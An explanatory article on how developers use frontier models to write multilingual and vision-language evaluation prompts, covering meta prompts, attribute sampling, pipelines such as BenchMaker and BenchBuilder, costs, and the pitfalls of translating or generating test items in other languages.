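# Writing multilingual and vision-language evaluation prompts with a frontier model: coverage, diversity and quality

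## What synthetic evaluation prompts are and why models write them

A synthetic evaluation prompt is a test question that one AI model writes for another. Developers use these prompts to compare language models, which read and write text, and vision-language models, which also take images as input. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. People used to write the questions themselves or borrow them from school and professional exams. Increasingly, developers describe the kind of question they want and have a strong model write it.

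An item is one test case. It contains a prompt, an image if the test needs one, and often a reference answer, which is the stored answer that counts as correct. The generator is the model that writes the items, and the target model is the model being tested. When a simple comparison with the reference answer isn't enough, another model, the judge, scores the target model's response. One system can fill all three roles. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement because of self-bias, the advantage a model can gain on a test that it wrote or judged.

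### One item, from instruction to score

*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for which people write only two texts. The first is a meta prompt, the instruction that tells the generator what kind of item to produce. The meta prompt for text asks for a question that will challenge language models and bring out their strengths or weaknesses. It leaves blanks for eight attributes: language, topic, subtopic, difficulty, style, writer, the writer's proficiency, and length. A program fills each blank with a sampled value for every new item. The writer might be a child, a senior or an expert, and difficulty ranges from "easy" to "arguably impossible to answer".

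One of the resulting English items is a request to explain how electric vehicles are disrupting car makers' supply chains, with examples involving tier-1 suppliers (the firms that sell parts directly to car makers) and a prediction of which automotive technologies will be obsolete by 2030. The meta prompt also includes instructions for the generator to write a reference answer and to put the prompt and reference between fixed start and end markers, so that a short program can extract and store them.

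The target model then answers the prompt, and its answer goes to the judge with the second human-written text, the judge prompt. The judge prompt lists the criteria (accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance, evidence, balance) and describes six levels, from 1 for "inadequate" to 6 for "outstanding". It also includes a warning that a long response is not necessarily a good one and an instruction to give a 1 to any response in the wrong language. The judge returns a written explanation and a number. Oddly, the published judge prompt for this task has slots for the item and the answer but none for the reference answer, so the judge can check the answer only against its own knowledge. The target model's benchmark score is its average over all items, and the benchmark ranks models by this score.

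Items with images are written the same way. The generator receives the image, and under the meta prompt it must not describe the image in the question and must avoid questions that a model could answer without seeing it.

### Closed and open-ended items

The electric-vehicle item has no single right answer, whereas each problem in GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, has one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark: the ability being measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match between the model's answer and the stored one. Such items are closed, because the reference answer determines whether a response is correct. Multiple-choice and true/false questions are also closed. An item is open-ended when many different responses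 would be good.

A closed item $i$ gets a mark $c_i$ of 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. The score over $n$ items is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$, the share answered correctly. Many benchmarks mix closed and open-ended items. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models design benchmarks, applies objective methods first. It uses exact matching for multiple-choice answers and, for short answers, numeric or symbolic matching, which can recognise 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. A judge then marks the remaining responses between 0 and 1 using a rubric (a written list of grading criteria), so that these marks can be averaged with the right-or-wrong ones. The average excludes responses that no method can score.

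Closed items give repeatable scores, but those scores are only as good as the reference answers, and the format restricts what the test can ask. A correct answer to an open-ended item can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two texts mean the same thing are language models. The judge model's mistakes and preferences therefore affect the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automation can push evaluators toward whatever machines score easily and away from what they wanted to know. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample of answers.

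"General capability" means different things for closed and open-ended items. With closed items it usually means an average over a set of separate tests, so its meaning depends on who chose the tests. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue from the AI Verify Foundation that lists seven general capabilities: language understanding, language generation, reasoning, knowledge and factuality, tool use, multilingualism, and handling long inputs. With open-ended items the phrase means something closer to usefulness to people who make requests. Pombal and colleagues apply it to real-world queries that call on core knowledge, instruction-following and conversation, and they add visual understanding for vision-language models. Their template is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public type their own questions and choose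 between two models' responses. A model could plausibly do well in one sense and poorly in the other, for instance by answering every multiple-choice question correctly but explaining itself badly.

### Why developers turned to model-written tests

The first reason is that old tests stop working. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when two things are true: the evaluators can no longer reliably tell the top models apart, and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Imagine a 400-item test on which the best model gets 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone would move it, is

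$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{400} + \frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{400}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points. By the usual 95% criterion the gap would have to exceed about 3.3 points before anyone should believe in it, and it is 2. Akhtar and colleagues are stricter still. By default they replace the number of items with its square root, so that very large benchmarks don't look artificially precise, which raises the standard error here to 7.5 points. Their saturation index, $\exp(-(\text{gap}/\text{standard error})^2)$, then comes to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

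Five models all scoring about 40% would be a different case, which they call stagnation, because the test may start separating models again once better ones arrive. Saturation can be a good sign, since it means that models can now do the task if the test was a good one. But a saturated test can't help a developer choose between two models. If the test was written by a model, the developer can keep the meta prompt and use a stronger generator to write new items, but still has to check whether those items are harder.

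Human writing is also slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues point out that good items need expert knowledge and several rounds of revision to remove ambiguities and shortcuts. Xu and colleagues describe models saturating leaderboards within months of a benchmark's release, so an expert-written test may be useful only briefly, while a generator can write a few hundred prompts for a few dollars. Crowdsourcing, as in Chatbot Arena, spreads the labour, but it needs enough users and is too slow and too public for a company testing internal versions of a model during development. The company may also need to keep its test material secret. The *BenchBench* generators work from a structured summary of a subject instead of the original questions, so a company could in principle build a test from its own documents without exposing them.

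For languages and images, the most important reason to have models write evaluation prompts is that there is often no existing test. Vintar and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of evaluation datasets are in English. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, call the coverage of other languages "wide but thin" because many appear somewhere, but often in a single dataset or for only a few kinds of task. Coverage is thinnest for low-resource languages, those with little digital text. The gap is wider for benchmarks that include images. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) reports that most papers introducing vision-language benchmarks give results only in English. The *PaMuk-Bench* (2026) team, which built a seven-language benchmark, knew of no earlier one that covered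 a varied range of image tasks with matching material in every language.

The older way to get tests in other languages was to translate English ones, but translation keeps their subject matter, so a question about American geography is still about American geography in Hungarian. With a generator, the developer changes the language attribute and asks for new items. However, models tend to be weakest in the languages that lack tests, so the generator is least dependable where tests are most needed.

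### Coverage, diversity and quality

Because a model can write thousands of items, the size of a test set is almost no indication of how good it is. Coverage, diversity and quality matter more. Coverage is which languages, tasks, topics and kinds of image the set includes. Diversity is how much the items differ from one another. Quality is whether each item has a clear question, a correct reference answer and, if there is an image, one that contains what the question asks about.

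Suppose a railway company wants to test a travel assistant in Portuguese and Swahili on three jobs: reading a photographed departure board, working out a fare, and replying to a complaint. The company requests two test items for each of the six combinations of language and job, or twelve in all.

Suppose the generator writes all twelve items in Portuguese, regardless of the language setting. Every item is sound and no two are alike, so quality and diversity are good, but half of what the company wanted to test is missing. The company can't detect this from the average score, only by counting items against its list of six combinations.

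Now suppose that all six combinations have two sound items, but the second item in each pair only changes the city or price in the first. The test then has coverage and quality but lacks diversity. A target model that passes one item of a pair will nearly always pass the other, so the twelve items provide about as much information as six. For a model that gets 75% right, the standard error is then about 18 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for twelve independent items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives another reason for wanting varied items, which is that a quirk shared by many items can affect the whole result. For example, if every fare in the test is a round number, the company learns little about how the model handles other fares.

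In the last version, the items cover all six combinations and differ properly from each other, but two are broken. One reference answer leaves out a child discount mentioned in the prompt, and one photograph cuts off the row of the departure board that the question asks about. A flawless target model would be marked wrong on these two of the twelve items. Worse, a target model that overlooks the discount, as the generator did, gets credit for the mistake. These items look hard in a table of scores because strong models fail them. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a separate check that flags items that are ambiguous, have a wrong reference answer or violate the instructions, so that broken items aren't mistaken for difficult ones.

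The line between coverage and diversity depends on how detailed the specification is. If the company adds "type of fare" to its specification, the repeated fare questions become a coverage problem. Usage also varies in the literature. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts diversity as one part of quality and uses "validity" for a property of the generated data itself, which differs from the term's meaning in the study of testing.

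### Validity

A test is valid to the extent that its score supports the claim someone makes from it. Bean and colleagues call this construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. Validity depends on both the test and the claim, so the same items can be valid for one claim and useless for another.

Suppose the railway company repairs everything and a target model scores 85%. The score is decent evidence that the model can handle these three jobs in these two languages on prompts like these, but poor evidence that it "speaks good Swahili", which takes in far more than boards, fares and complaints. As a test of Swahili, the prompts lack what psychologists call content validity, meaning that the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing measured. The company can check coverage by counting items against its list, but content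 validity depends on whether the list itself was right.

The items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that the author could have used, and how the author chooses them limits what the results can show. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with harder numbers. A generator's habits can also limit a test. If real passengers type half-sentences full of misspellings and the generator writes tidy paragraphs, the company hasn't tested the assistant on the kind of messages its customers send. Extra demands in the task also distort results. When a test requires a strict output format, a model that reasons well but formats badly looks like one that can't reason.

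How much a test has to get right also depends on the kind of claim it supports. To say model A is better than model B at these jobs, the company needs items that separate the two fairly, even if all the items are somewhat too easy. To say model A is good enough for passengers to use, it needs items about as hard as passengers' real requests. To say a model is worse in Swahili than in Portuguese, it needs Swahili items that are as hard as the Portuguese ones. A set can fail to provide these even when its coverage, diversity and quality are all good.

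## Generating general-capability prompts from a specification

The railway company could specify its test as six combinations because it knew what its assistant was for. A developer who wants to test general capability has no such list, since users might ask about almost anything. The specification has to describe a range of possible requests, and a program then draws individual requests from it. In Pombal and colleagues' method, the developer defines the task, lists attributes and their values, samples a combination at random, fills in the meta prompt, runs the generator, and then parses and filters the output.

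### The steps, with an invented item

The task determines which attributes are relevant. For their translation benchmark, Pombal and colleagues dropped difficulty, writer and proficiency from the general-capability list, added a second language, and had the generator write a text together with its translation. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) describes a method that puts far more work into defining the task. Domain experts first fill in a schema about the goals, scope and context of the evaluation, because purely synthetic items are often unrealistic, redundant or out of scope.

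Next come the values. The general-capability lists contain 81 topics, from tech innovation to poetry, and each topic has its own subtopics. There are also five levels of difficulty, 18 styles, 12 kinds of writer, four levels of writing proficiency and four lengths. Suppose the random draw for one item gives English, food and agriculture, urban farming, medium difficulty, informal style, a senior as the writer, low proficiency and short length. The generator then receives something like this:

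> Write a prompt for comparing chatbots, and a reference answer to it. Language: English. Topic: food and agriculture. Subtopic: urban farming. Difficulty: medium. Style: informal. Writer: a senior. Writing proficiency: low. Length: short.

The real meta prompt adds four guidelines. The generator must follow the values strictly, leave room for varied responses, avoid prompts tailored to one model's abilities or training data, and make the prompt engaging and thought-provoking. The last guideline sits awkwardly with the attributes, because a real senior with a gardening problem isn't trying to provoke thought. A generator that resolves the conflict in favour of realism might write:

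> the yard behind my flat only gets sun til noon. since my operation i cant lift more than 5 kilo. what veg can i start in april and how do i water it

Its reference answer might be: "Lettuce, radishes and chard manage on half a day of sun, and you can sow them in April. Use pots of three litres or less, which stay under 5 kg even when the compost is wet. Carry water in a two-litre bottle instead of a watering can, and water when the top of the compost feels dry."

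Next, the program parses the output. If the generator left out a start or end marker, the program can't extract the two texts and the developer has to try again. But parsing only checks the format. If the reference answer had recommended tomatoes in a 20-litre tub, the item would still have parsed, and only a reader who remembered the lifting limit would have caught the mistake.

Pipelines differ most in the filters they use to catch it. Pombal and colleagues attach a safety score to each item and advise users to review the items themselves. They also had Claude Sonnet 3.5 check whether the items matched their attribute values, and it judged that 95.8% of the English ones did. It gave the top mark to only 7.4% of the English reference answers and the second-highest mark to another 89.2%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had also written the items, so it was grading its own work.

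Format checks have proved a poor substitute for checking content. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia (2026) had AI agents build software-engineering test cases from plain-language specifications. The system packaged 196 of the 198 cases successfully, but only 180 met every criterion when Bouzenia compared each case with its source, the specification and the expected outcome. Zheng and colleagues filtered out roughly a tenth of their generated items, keeping about 15,000 of 16,700.

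Developers also have to choose which model generates the prompts. How well a model answers questions is a weaker guide to this choice than it might seem. Zheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.37 between how well models answer benchmark questions and how well they design benchmarks.

### What 9.8 million combinations amount to

With the language fixed to English, the attributes other than topic and subtopic allow

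$$5 \times 18 \times 12 \times 4 \times 4 = 17{,}280$$

combinations. The lists contain 569 topic–subtopic pairs, and $569 \times 17{,}280$ gives the 9,832,320 combinations that Pombal and colleagues report. They generated 500 English items, which touch about 0.005% of the combinations, or one in roughly 20,000.

The evaluation does not need an item for every combination. With 500 random draws, each level of difficulty gets about 100 items and each style about 28. A specific combination of style and writer, such as an informal senior, comes up a little over twice on average. Coverage of subtopics is weaker. There are more pairs of topic and subtopic than items, so at least 69 pairs must go unused, and if every pair is equally likely, the expected number is about 236, or 41%. In the published frequencies, no general-capability items cover the subtopics of artificial intelligence, remote work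 or vaccination programmes.

The bigger problem is that 9.8 million is not a count of distinct prompts. The list for poetry contains "modernism" twice, which alone produces 17,280 exact duplicates. Other combinations differ only in name. "Electric vehicles" appears under both the automotive industry and transportation, and a generator is unlikely to treat "informal" and "casual" as different styles. One combination in 36 pairs a "concise" or "minimalist" style with a "very long" prompt, so the generator has to ignore one of the two instructions. The count can also be too low, because a generator run twice on the same combination will usually write two different prompts, possibly about different things.

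The number of combinations also grows with every attribute, even one that has no effect on the questions. Adding the writer's favourite colour, with ten values, would raise the count to 98 million but probably produce no new questions. Pombal and colleagues found that adding useful attributes brought the benchmark's model ranking closer to the human one, but a developer can't tell from the count which attributes are useful.

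### BenchMaker: attributes from the model

Pombal and colleagues fix the attribute lists before generation starts. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchMaker, a system in which the developer supplies only a written statement of what the test should assess. The generator, GPT-4o mini by default, expands the statement into a task description and proposes attributes and values. A program then draws a random set of these for each item, a technique known as AttrPrompt. Each item is a multiple-choice question with a written rationale for its answer. *Silencer* (2025) pools attributes from several models to reduce self-bias.

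Yuan and colleagues tested AttrPrompt on generating items modelled on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The vocabulary became more varied, with word entropy rising from 7.09 to 8.27. They also measured knowledge diversity by comparing the pattern of right and wrong answers from twelve models across items. If two items test the same skill, mostly the same models should fail both. Knowledge diversity barely changed, from 0.365 to 0.360. The random attributes therefore varied the wording but had little effect on the range of skills tested, which is an example of the favourite-colour problem. The extra constraints also seem to have caused mistakes. Faithfulness, a judge's score for whether the question is clear and its answer correct, fell from 0.67 to 0.61 on a scale where the human-written benchmark gets 1.

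BenchMaker adds further stages to fix this. The generator checks its work at each step and restarts the item if it finds an error. It then answers its own question several times. If the majority answer differs from the stored one, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and chooses between them. The share of attempts that disagree with the stored answer also serves as a difficulty label, $\beta$. If three attempts out of ten disagree, $\beta$ is 0.3. The system shows the generator some of the hardest items so far and requests a harder one. Because this tends to produce similar items, the generator writes five candidates, and the system keeps the one whose wording differs most from the examples.

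The label was necessary because requesting a difficulty level hardly worked. Yuan and colleagues specified levels from 1 (early elementary school) to 10 (the best humans or beyond). On items modelled on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam benchmark, the requested level had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the models' actual error rate, compared with 0.415 for $\beta$. This is a reason to doubt the difficulty attribute in other meta prompts too, although generators stronger than GPT-4o mini may do better.

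One of BenchMaker's published sample items shows that a question can look harder than it is. The reader must use integration to find the probability that a randomly chosen balcony in an apartment building with irregular balconies is larger than 8 square metres. But every balcony has an area of 14 square metres, so the probability is 1. The item also refers to an accompanying diagram, but there isn't one.

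The difficulty label does not separate hard questions from questions with wrong stored answers, since both produce disagreement. Selecting for high $\beta$ may therefore select for errors. The MATH results are consistent with this. The checks raised faithfulness to 1.02, but it fell back to 0.93 once the system pushed for harder items. Yuan and colleagues also examined 80 items by hand and found six faulty ones, three with wrong answers and three with no correct option. That is 7.5%, but with a sample of 80 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%. A judge model flagged five of the 80 items, including only three of the six faulty ones.

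### STELLAR-E: optional stages for diversity and difficulty

Banks and hospitals often can't test a model on real customer or patient data. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Deutsche Bank for such cases. Its main input is a hand-written list of question types, each representing a domain of interest. The generator proposes topics for each type. In each round, it then receives five random topics and writes 50 instructions, producing about 2,500 instructions over 50 rounds. It writes the answers in a separate step.

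A second model scores each instruction and answer from 1 to 10 on criteria such as relevance and correctness. Items that score below 8 go back to the generator with feedback, and the system discards them only after repeated failures. Sordo and colleagues prefer this to filtering alone because deleting weak items can leave far fewer items than the developer wanted.

The two optional stages target the same weaknesses that BenchMaker targets. In the difficulty stage, the generator rephrases instructions to make models fail, and a judge keeps those it rates at least 8 for difficulty. The diversity stage turns each finished instruction-answer pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removes pairs whose embeddings are too close to another pair's.

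To see whether synthetic questions could replace a human-made test, Sordo and colleagues imitated Mintaka, a question-answering benchmark with professional translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.17 out of 10 on the English original and 9.43 on the basic synthetic version, so the synthetic questions were easier. Adding the diversity stage lowered the score to 9.14, and using both stages lowered it to 8.74. Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, scored 5.69 on the original and 6.78 on the synthetic version with both stages. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 2.48 points on the original to 1.96 on the synthetic version. That seems a worse fault than being slightly too easy for every model, because the test is meant to tell models apart.

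In Italian, the strong model scored 8.23 on a plain machine translation of Mintaka, which is closer to its 8.00 on the original than the 8.58 it scored on the best synthetic set. The evidence is also limited to one reference benchmark and two tested models, with no human evaluation, and Gemini models did the generating, filtering and judging. Two sets with matching averages can also be hard for different reasons. Llama's total scores on the original and synthetic Italian sets were nearly equal, but its lowest component score was for relevance on the original and for accuracy on the synthetic set.

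### BenchBuilder: selecting what people really typed

A developer can select real prompts instead of inventing them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) starts with 200,000 prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena. Its pipeline, BenchBuilder, removes duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English, then groups the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo checks each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The pipeline keeps prompts that have at least six of these qualities and topics whose prompts average at least five, which leaves just over 500 topics. The benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, takes two prompts from each of 250 of these topics, chosen at random.

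Real users wrote these prompts, so the wording is realistic. The selection is less representative, because it drops about seven-eighths of the topics and leaves mostly technical problem-solving. The question about the shady yard would probably not be selected, because it needs neither creativity nor much technical precision. Li and colleagues acknowledge the technical slant and the lack of non-English and multi-turn prompts.

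BenchBuilder also needs a large store of user prompts. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on 150,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, so it isn't tied to one platform. But a developer working in a language with few chatbot users, or on a product that hasn't launched, has few or no prompts to select from.

### What the items cost

| Test set | Items | Reported cost | Cost per item |
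|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker with GPT-4o mini (Yuan and colleagues) | 500 per subject | about $2.50 | $0.005 |
| Zero-shot Benchmarking, English (Pombal and colleagues) | 500 | about $5 | $0.01 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (Li and colleagues) | 500 | about $500 | $1 |
| GPQA, science questions written by experts (Li and colleagues) | 500 | over $120,000 | over $240 |

Pombal and colleagues give a slightly lower figure for GPQA, more than $100,000. The synthetic set looks at least 20,000 times cheaper by either figure, but the costs being compared don't cover the same things.

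The $500 for Arena-Hard-Auto is the estimated price of having GPT-4-Turbo read 200,000 prompts of about 250 tokens (word fragments) each, at $10 per million tokens. Using Llama-3-70B, an open model, would cost about $45. The prompts were free because Chatbot Arena's users had already typed them. The estimate excludes the cost of running the platform and of testing, which is about $20 per model.

The $5 presumably covers only the generator's fees, not the time people spent on the meta prompt and attribute lists, or any human reading of the items. GPQA's budget also covered checking, in which two other experts and three skilled non-experts attempted each question. If a developer paid someone $30 an hour to spend five minutes on each of the 500 synthetic items, the work would take about 42 hours and cost $1,250, or 250 times the price of generating them. The developer would have to pay that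 again for every further language, and find a checker who reads that language well.

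## Producing the prompts in many languages

A developer who has a checked set of English items and also wants to test in Japanese can translate the items, translate them and have a language model rewrite the translations, have the generator write new items directly in Japanese, or collect questions that Japanese speakers have already written. Translation keeps items comparable across languages but also keeps the English topics. Items written directly in Japanese have topics that suit its speakers but can't be compared with the English items in the same way.

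### One item by four routes

Suppose the English item is "Dinner for four came to $120 before the tip. We want to leave a normal tip and split everything evenly. How much does each of us pay?" A normal American tip is about 20%, so the total is $144 and the reference answer is $36. The four routes might produce the following versions, translated back into English.

| Route | Japanese item | Reference answer |
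|---|---|---|
| Translation | Dinner for four came to $120 before the advice. We want to leave normal advice and split everything evenly. How much does each of us pay? | $36 |
| Translation, then rewriting | Dinner for four was $120, not counting the tip. If we leave the usual tip and split the total equally, how much is it per person? | $36 |
| In-language generation | Four of us from the office went out and the bill was 25,000 yen. Our section chief put in 10,000 and the other three are splitting the rest. How much do I owe? | 5,000 yen |
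| Local material | I'm organising the year-end party. There are nine of us, two don't drink and one is only coming for the last hour. What should I charge everyone? | None |

The translated item has the wrong sense of "tip". Current translation systems would probably avoid that mistake, but even a flawless translation would be odd, because people in Japan rarely tip. A target model could fail the item because it lacks knowledge of American customs, and the developer might attribute the failure to poor Japanese. Translation does make scores easier to compare across languages. If a model scores 80% in English and 65% in Japanese on the same questions, a difference in topics can't explain the gap.

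Rewriting the item with a second model can fix the wording but leave the tip in. The model might also change the question. For example, to make the Japanese sound natural, it might replace the tip with a service charge, which some Japanese restaurants add, often at 10%. The item would then read better, but the correct answer would be $33 and the stored answer would still be $36.

The generated item is something a Japanese speaker might really ask, and it even has the boss paying more than everyone else. But it gives every number and needs only a subtraction and a division, while the English item requires calculating a percentage and knowing something about restaurants. If a model gets the Japanese item right and the English one wrong, the developer learns almost nothing about which language the model handles better.

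Collected questions, perhaps from an advice site, are the most authentic and the hardest to use. They have no reference answers, the developer needs permission to use them, and the target model may have been trained on the original pages and their replies.

### Rewriting a machine translation

In *Aya Vision*, Dash, Nan and colleagues (2025) used the translate-then-rewrite route to produce about five million examples. These were training data for a family of vision-language models at Cohere, not a test set. They started with English questions and answers about images and translated samples of these into 22 languages with NLLB-3.3B, a dedicated translation model. They then gave Command R+, Cohere's general language model, each English text with its translation and instructed it to make the translation fluent while keeping the original's meaning, tone and formatting.

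A quality-estimation model scored the translations before and after rewriting. Such a model compares a translation with its source, so it needs no human translation, and its scores typically run from 0 to 1. The average over the 22 languages rose from 0.7455 to 0.8293, but the gain was very uneven. Traditional Chinese rose from 0.4436 to 0.7997, while Hindi rose only from 0.7001 to 0.7124 and had the lowest score after rewriting. The average counts Chinese twice, once for each script, and those two entries account for over a quarter of the total gain. Without them, the average gain is about 0.067 instead of 0.084.

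The published examples contain both repairs and new mistakes. In Chinese, NLLB translated "French press" as "French media", and Command R+ corrected it to the coffee maker. But in a list of the parts of the heart, NLLB garbled "mitral valve", and Command R+ replaced it with "centre of the heart". In a Hindi example, the English answer cites an old refrigerator, a stained countertop and outdated wallpaper as signs that a kitchen hasn't been renovated recently. NLLB's translation kept all three, but the rewritten answer mentions only old appliances and general wear. A quality score can easily miss errors like these because the rewritten text is fluent, so finding them takes separate checks.

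A few such slips among millions of training examples probably do little harm, but in a test, a single slip such as a wrong heart valve can make an item unanswerable. A test also needs the same items in every language to allow the comparison that made translation attractive, so the sampling would have to change. Dash and colleagues drew a different random subset of the English pool for each language so that their models wouldn't see the same content repeatedly. For their own test set, AyaVisionBench, they used Google Translate instead and had people verify every translation.

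### Adapting a prompt to a place

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of what goes wrong when people translate test prompts. It describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and similar government offices tested two models in ten languages, including English. Participants produced over 6,000 new translated prompts with a mix of human and machine translation, and native speakers validated the results. These were safety prompts, such as requests for private information or for help with a crime, but a capability test would run into most of the same translation problems.

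The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a short early account of the exercise, describes the aim as finding out whether results change with the language, for example when "the exact same prompt" appears in Japanese. The full report's main lesson about datasets is that literal translation isn't enough, and that names, locations and literary references may need adapting. This lesson is in tension with the aim, since an adapted prompt is no longer exactly the same. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence across languages is hard to achieve even by rewriting every prompt from scratch.

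Some of the problems were caused by a single word. The Malay version of an English prompt about forging handwriting used *menyalin* ("copy"), which sounds much more innocent, and this affected the model's response. In another prompt, the model had to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version had "Helo", and the model refused because that isn't an English word. Both prompts would look fine to someone skimming the Malay.

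Telugu speakers often write English words in Telugu script, and many technical terms have no clear Telugu equivalent, so a translation that avoids English words can sound less natural than one that keeps them. Some of the Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so any mistake in the first translation carried over to the second. The Farsi prompts used formal Farsi, although people may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which differs substantially.

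A correctly translated prompt can still fail to test what it was written to test, as happened with Cantonese. Cantonese has no standard written form, and the machine translations kept producing Mandarin and simplified characters. The Canadian team that prepared the prompts therefore chose Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters, with Hong Kong's versions of celebrities' names. But it judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Canadian copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement became a harmless request.

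The correct response depended on the country, which the language didn't determine. The same is true of many capability items, such as questions about tax, school grades or emergency phone numbers. If a meta prompt sets only the language, the generator may write a Spanish item for Spain without naming the country, and the target model may answer it for Peru. Adding the country as an attribute easily fixes this.

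Singapore's team, which handled Malay, suggested agreeing in advance on a list of verbs and nouns with matching connotations in every language, then adding the local details, as a compromise between literal translation and free rewriting. For the restaurant item, the developer could keep the same arithmetic steps and vary the setting. The English version becomes "$120 plus a 20% tip", and the Japanese version "12,000 yen plus a 10% service charge". The answers are $36 and 3,300 yen. The item no longer tests whether a model knows how much to tip, but that knowledge wasn't comparable between the two countries.

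### How well models write in other languages

In-language generation is only as good as the generator's command of the language. The best evidence on this also comes from training data.

Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, had ten models produce training examples in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish, then trained small models on the output. Each generator's score combines how much the small models improved with the diversity, fluency and judge's rating of the data. Gemma 3 27B came first with an average of 0.726. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.140, below the much smaller Gemma 3 4B at 0.469. Neither a generator's size nor its average score on multilingual benchmarks significantly predicted how well it did. Only nine of the models had a known size, so this doesn't show that size is irrelevant, but it's a good reason not to assume that the biggest model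 writes good Arabic.

Miranda and colleagues also compared methods, using three of the generators in three languages. In German, all three did best when they wrote new prompts and answers from a few examples. In Arabic and Indonesian, each did better either by translating English prompts and then answering them or by answering prompts that already existed in the language. Which of these two methods worked better varied by generator, and some of the differences between methods were tiny (1.196 against 1.189 for Gemma in Indonesian). Miranda and colleagues suspect that the German examples were better. If so, a developer who wants new items in a smaller language should first pay native speakers to write a few good examples.

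In *The Role of Synthetic Data in Multilingual, Multi-cultural AI Systems*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built Updesh, a set of 9.5 million training examples in 13 Indian languages. They translated mathematics problems and logic puzzles from English because they considered reasoning to depend little on language or culture. For dialogues, stories and cultural questions, they gave a generator Wikipedia pages in the target language. These pages supply facts that the generator might otherwise invent. They found the cultural pages by following Wikipedia's categories for the culture of India and its states, which contained tens of thousands of entries on subjects such as festivals, dishes and buildings.

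Native speakers then rated 2,000 of the generated texts in five of the languages, on criteria such as fluency and cultural relevance. Of 10,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, only 27 were zeros. Outright failures were therefore rare, but the texts may not all have read naturally, because one that was understandable but stilted could still get a 1. GPT-4o's ratings of the same texts matched the native speakers' fairly well on toxic content, but much less on whether the language was plausible. A developer who can't read Gujarati therefore can't rely on a model like GPT-4o to judge whether the Gujarati sounds right.

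The model sometimes wrote in the wrong language. Automatic filters for wrong-language and excessively repetitive text discarded about 17% of the examples that involved translating English into an Indian language, but under 2% in most other categories. Results were worst for Assamese, because the model often wrote Bengali, a related language that shares its script. If such items got into a test, the developer's published Assamese scores would partly measure performance in Bengali.

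The lessons about writing quality also apply to tests. A developer should choose the generator separately for each language, run a language check on every item, supply local source material and pay native speakers to read the results. Splitting the work as Updesh does also makes sense, as long as the translated items are independent of culture. The restaurant item, for example, looks like simple arithmetic but depends on culture.

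The measured benefits to the trained models don't carry over to tests, because data that improves a model on average can still contain too many broken items for a fair test. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda and colleagues found that a generator from the same family as the trained model is a useful default. That choice could harm a test, because a generator from the same family as a target model is a possible source of self-bias. The generators in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones very likely write better in all of these languages, but neither study can show whether the gap between German and Arabic, or between Hindi and Assamese, has closed.

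### Questions from real exams

Another way to get cultural coverage, instead of generating prompts with a model, is to collect what people in each country have already written. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda et al., 2025) does this with exams. It contains 20,911 multiple-choice questions in 18 languages, on subjects from sociology to driving licences, and 55% of the questions require an image. Volunteers in 20 countries collected the exams in their original languages from government websites, question banks and other public archives.

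Most of the work was checking. Two people independently approved each exam, including its licence. Software and language models extracted the questions from the files, and people confirmed that every image belonged to its question. Two more reviewers then checked the files. If, after these checks, every tested model failed the same question, the team looked for a missing image or a wrong answer, and reviewed the whole exam if it found one.

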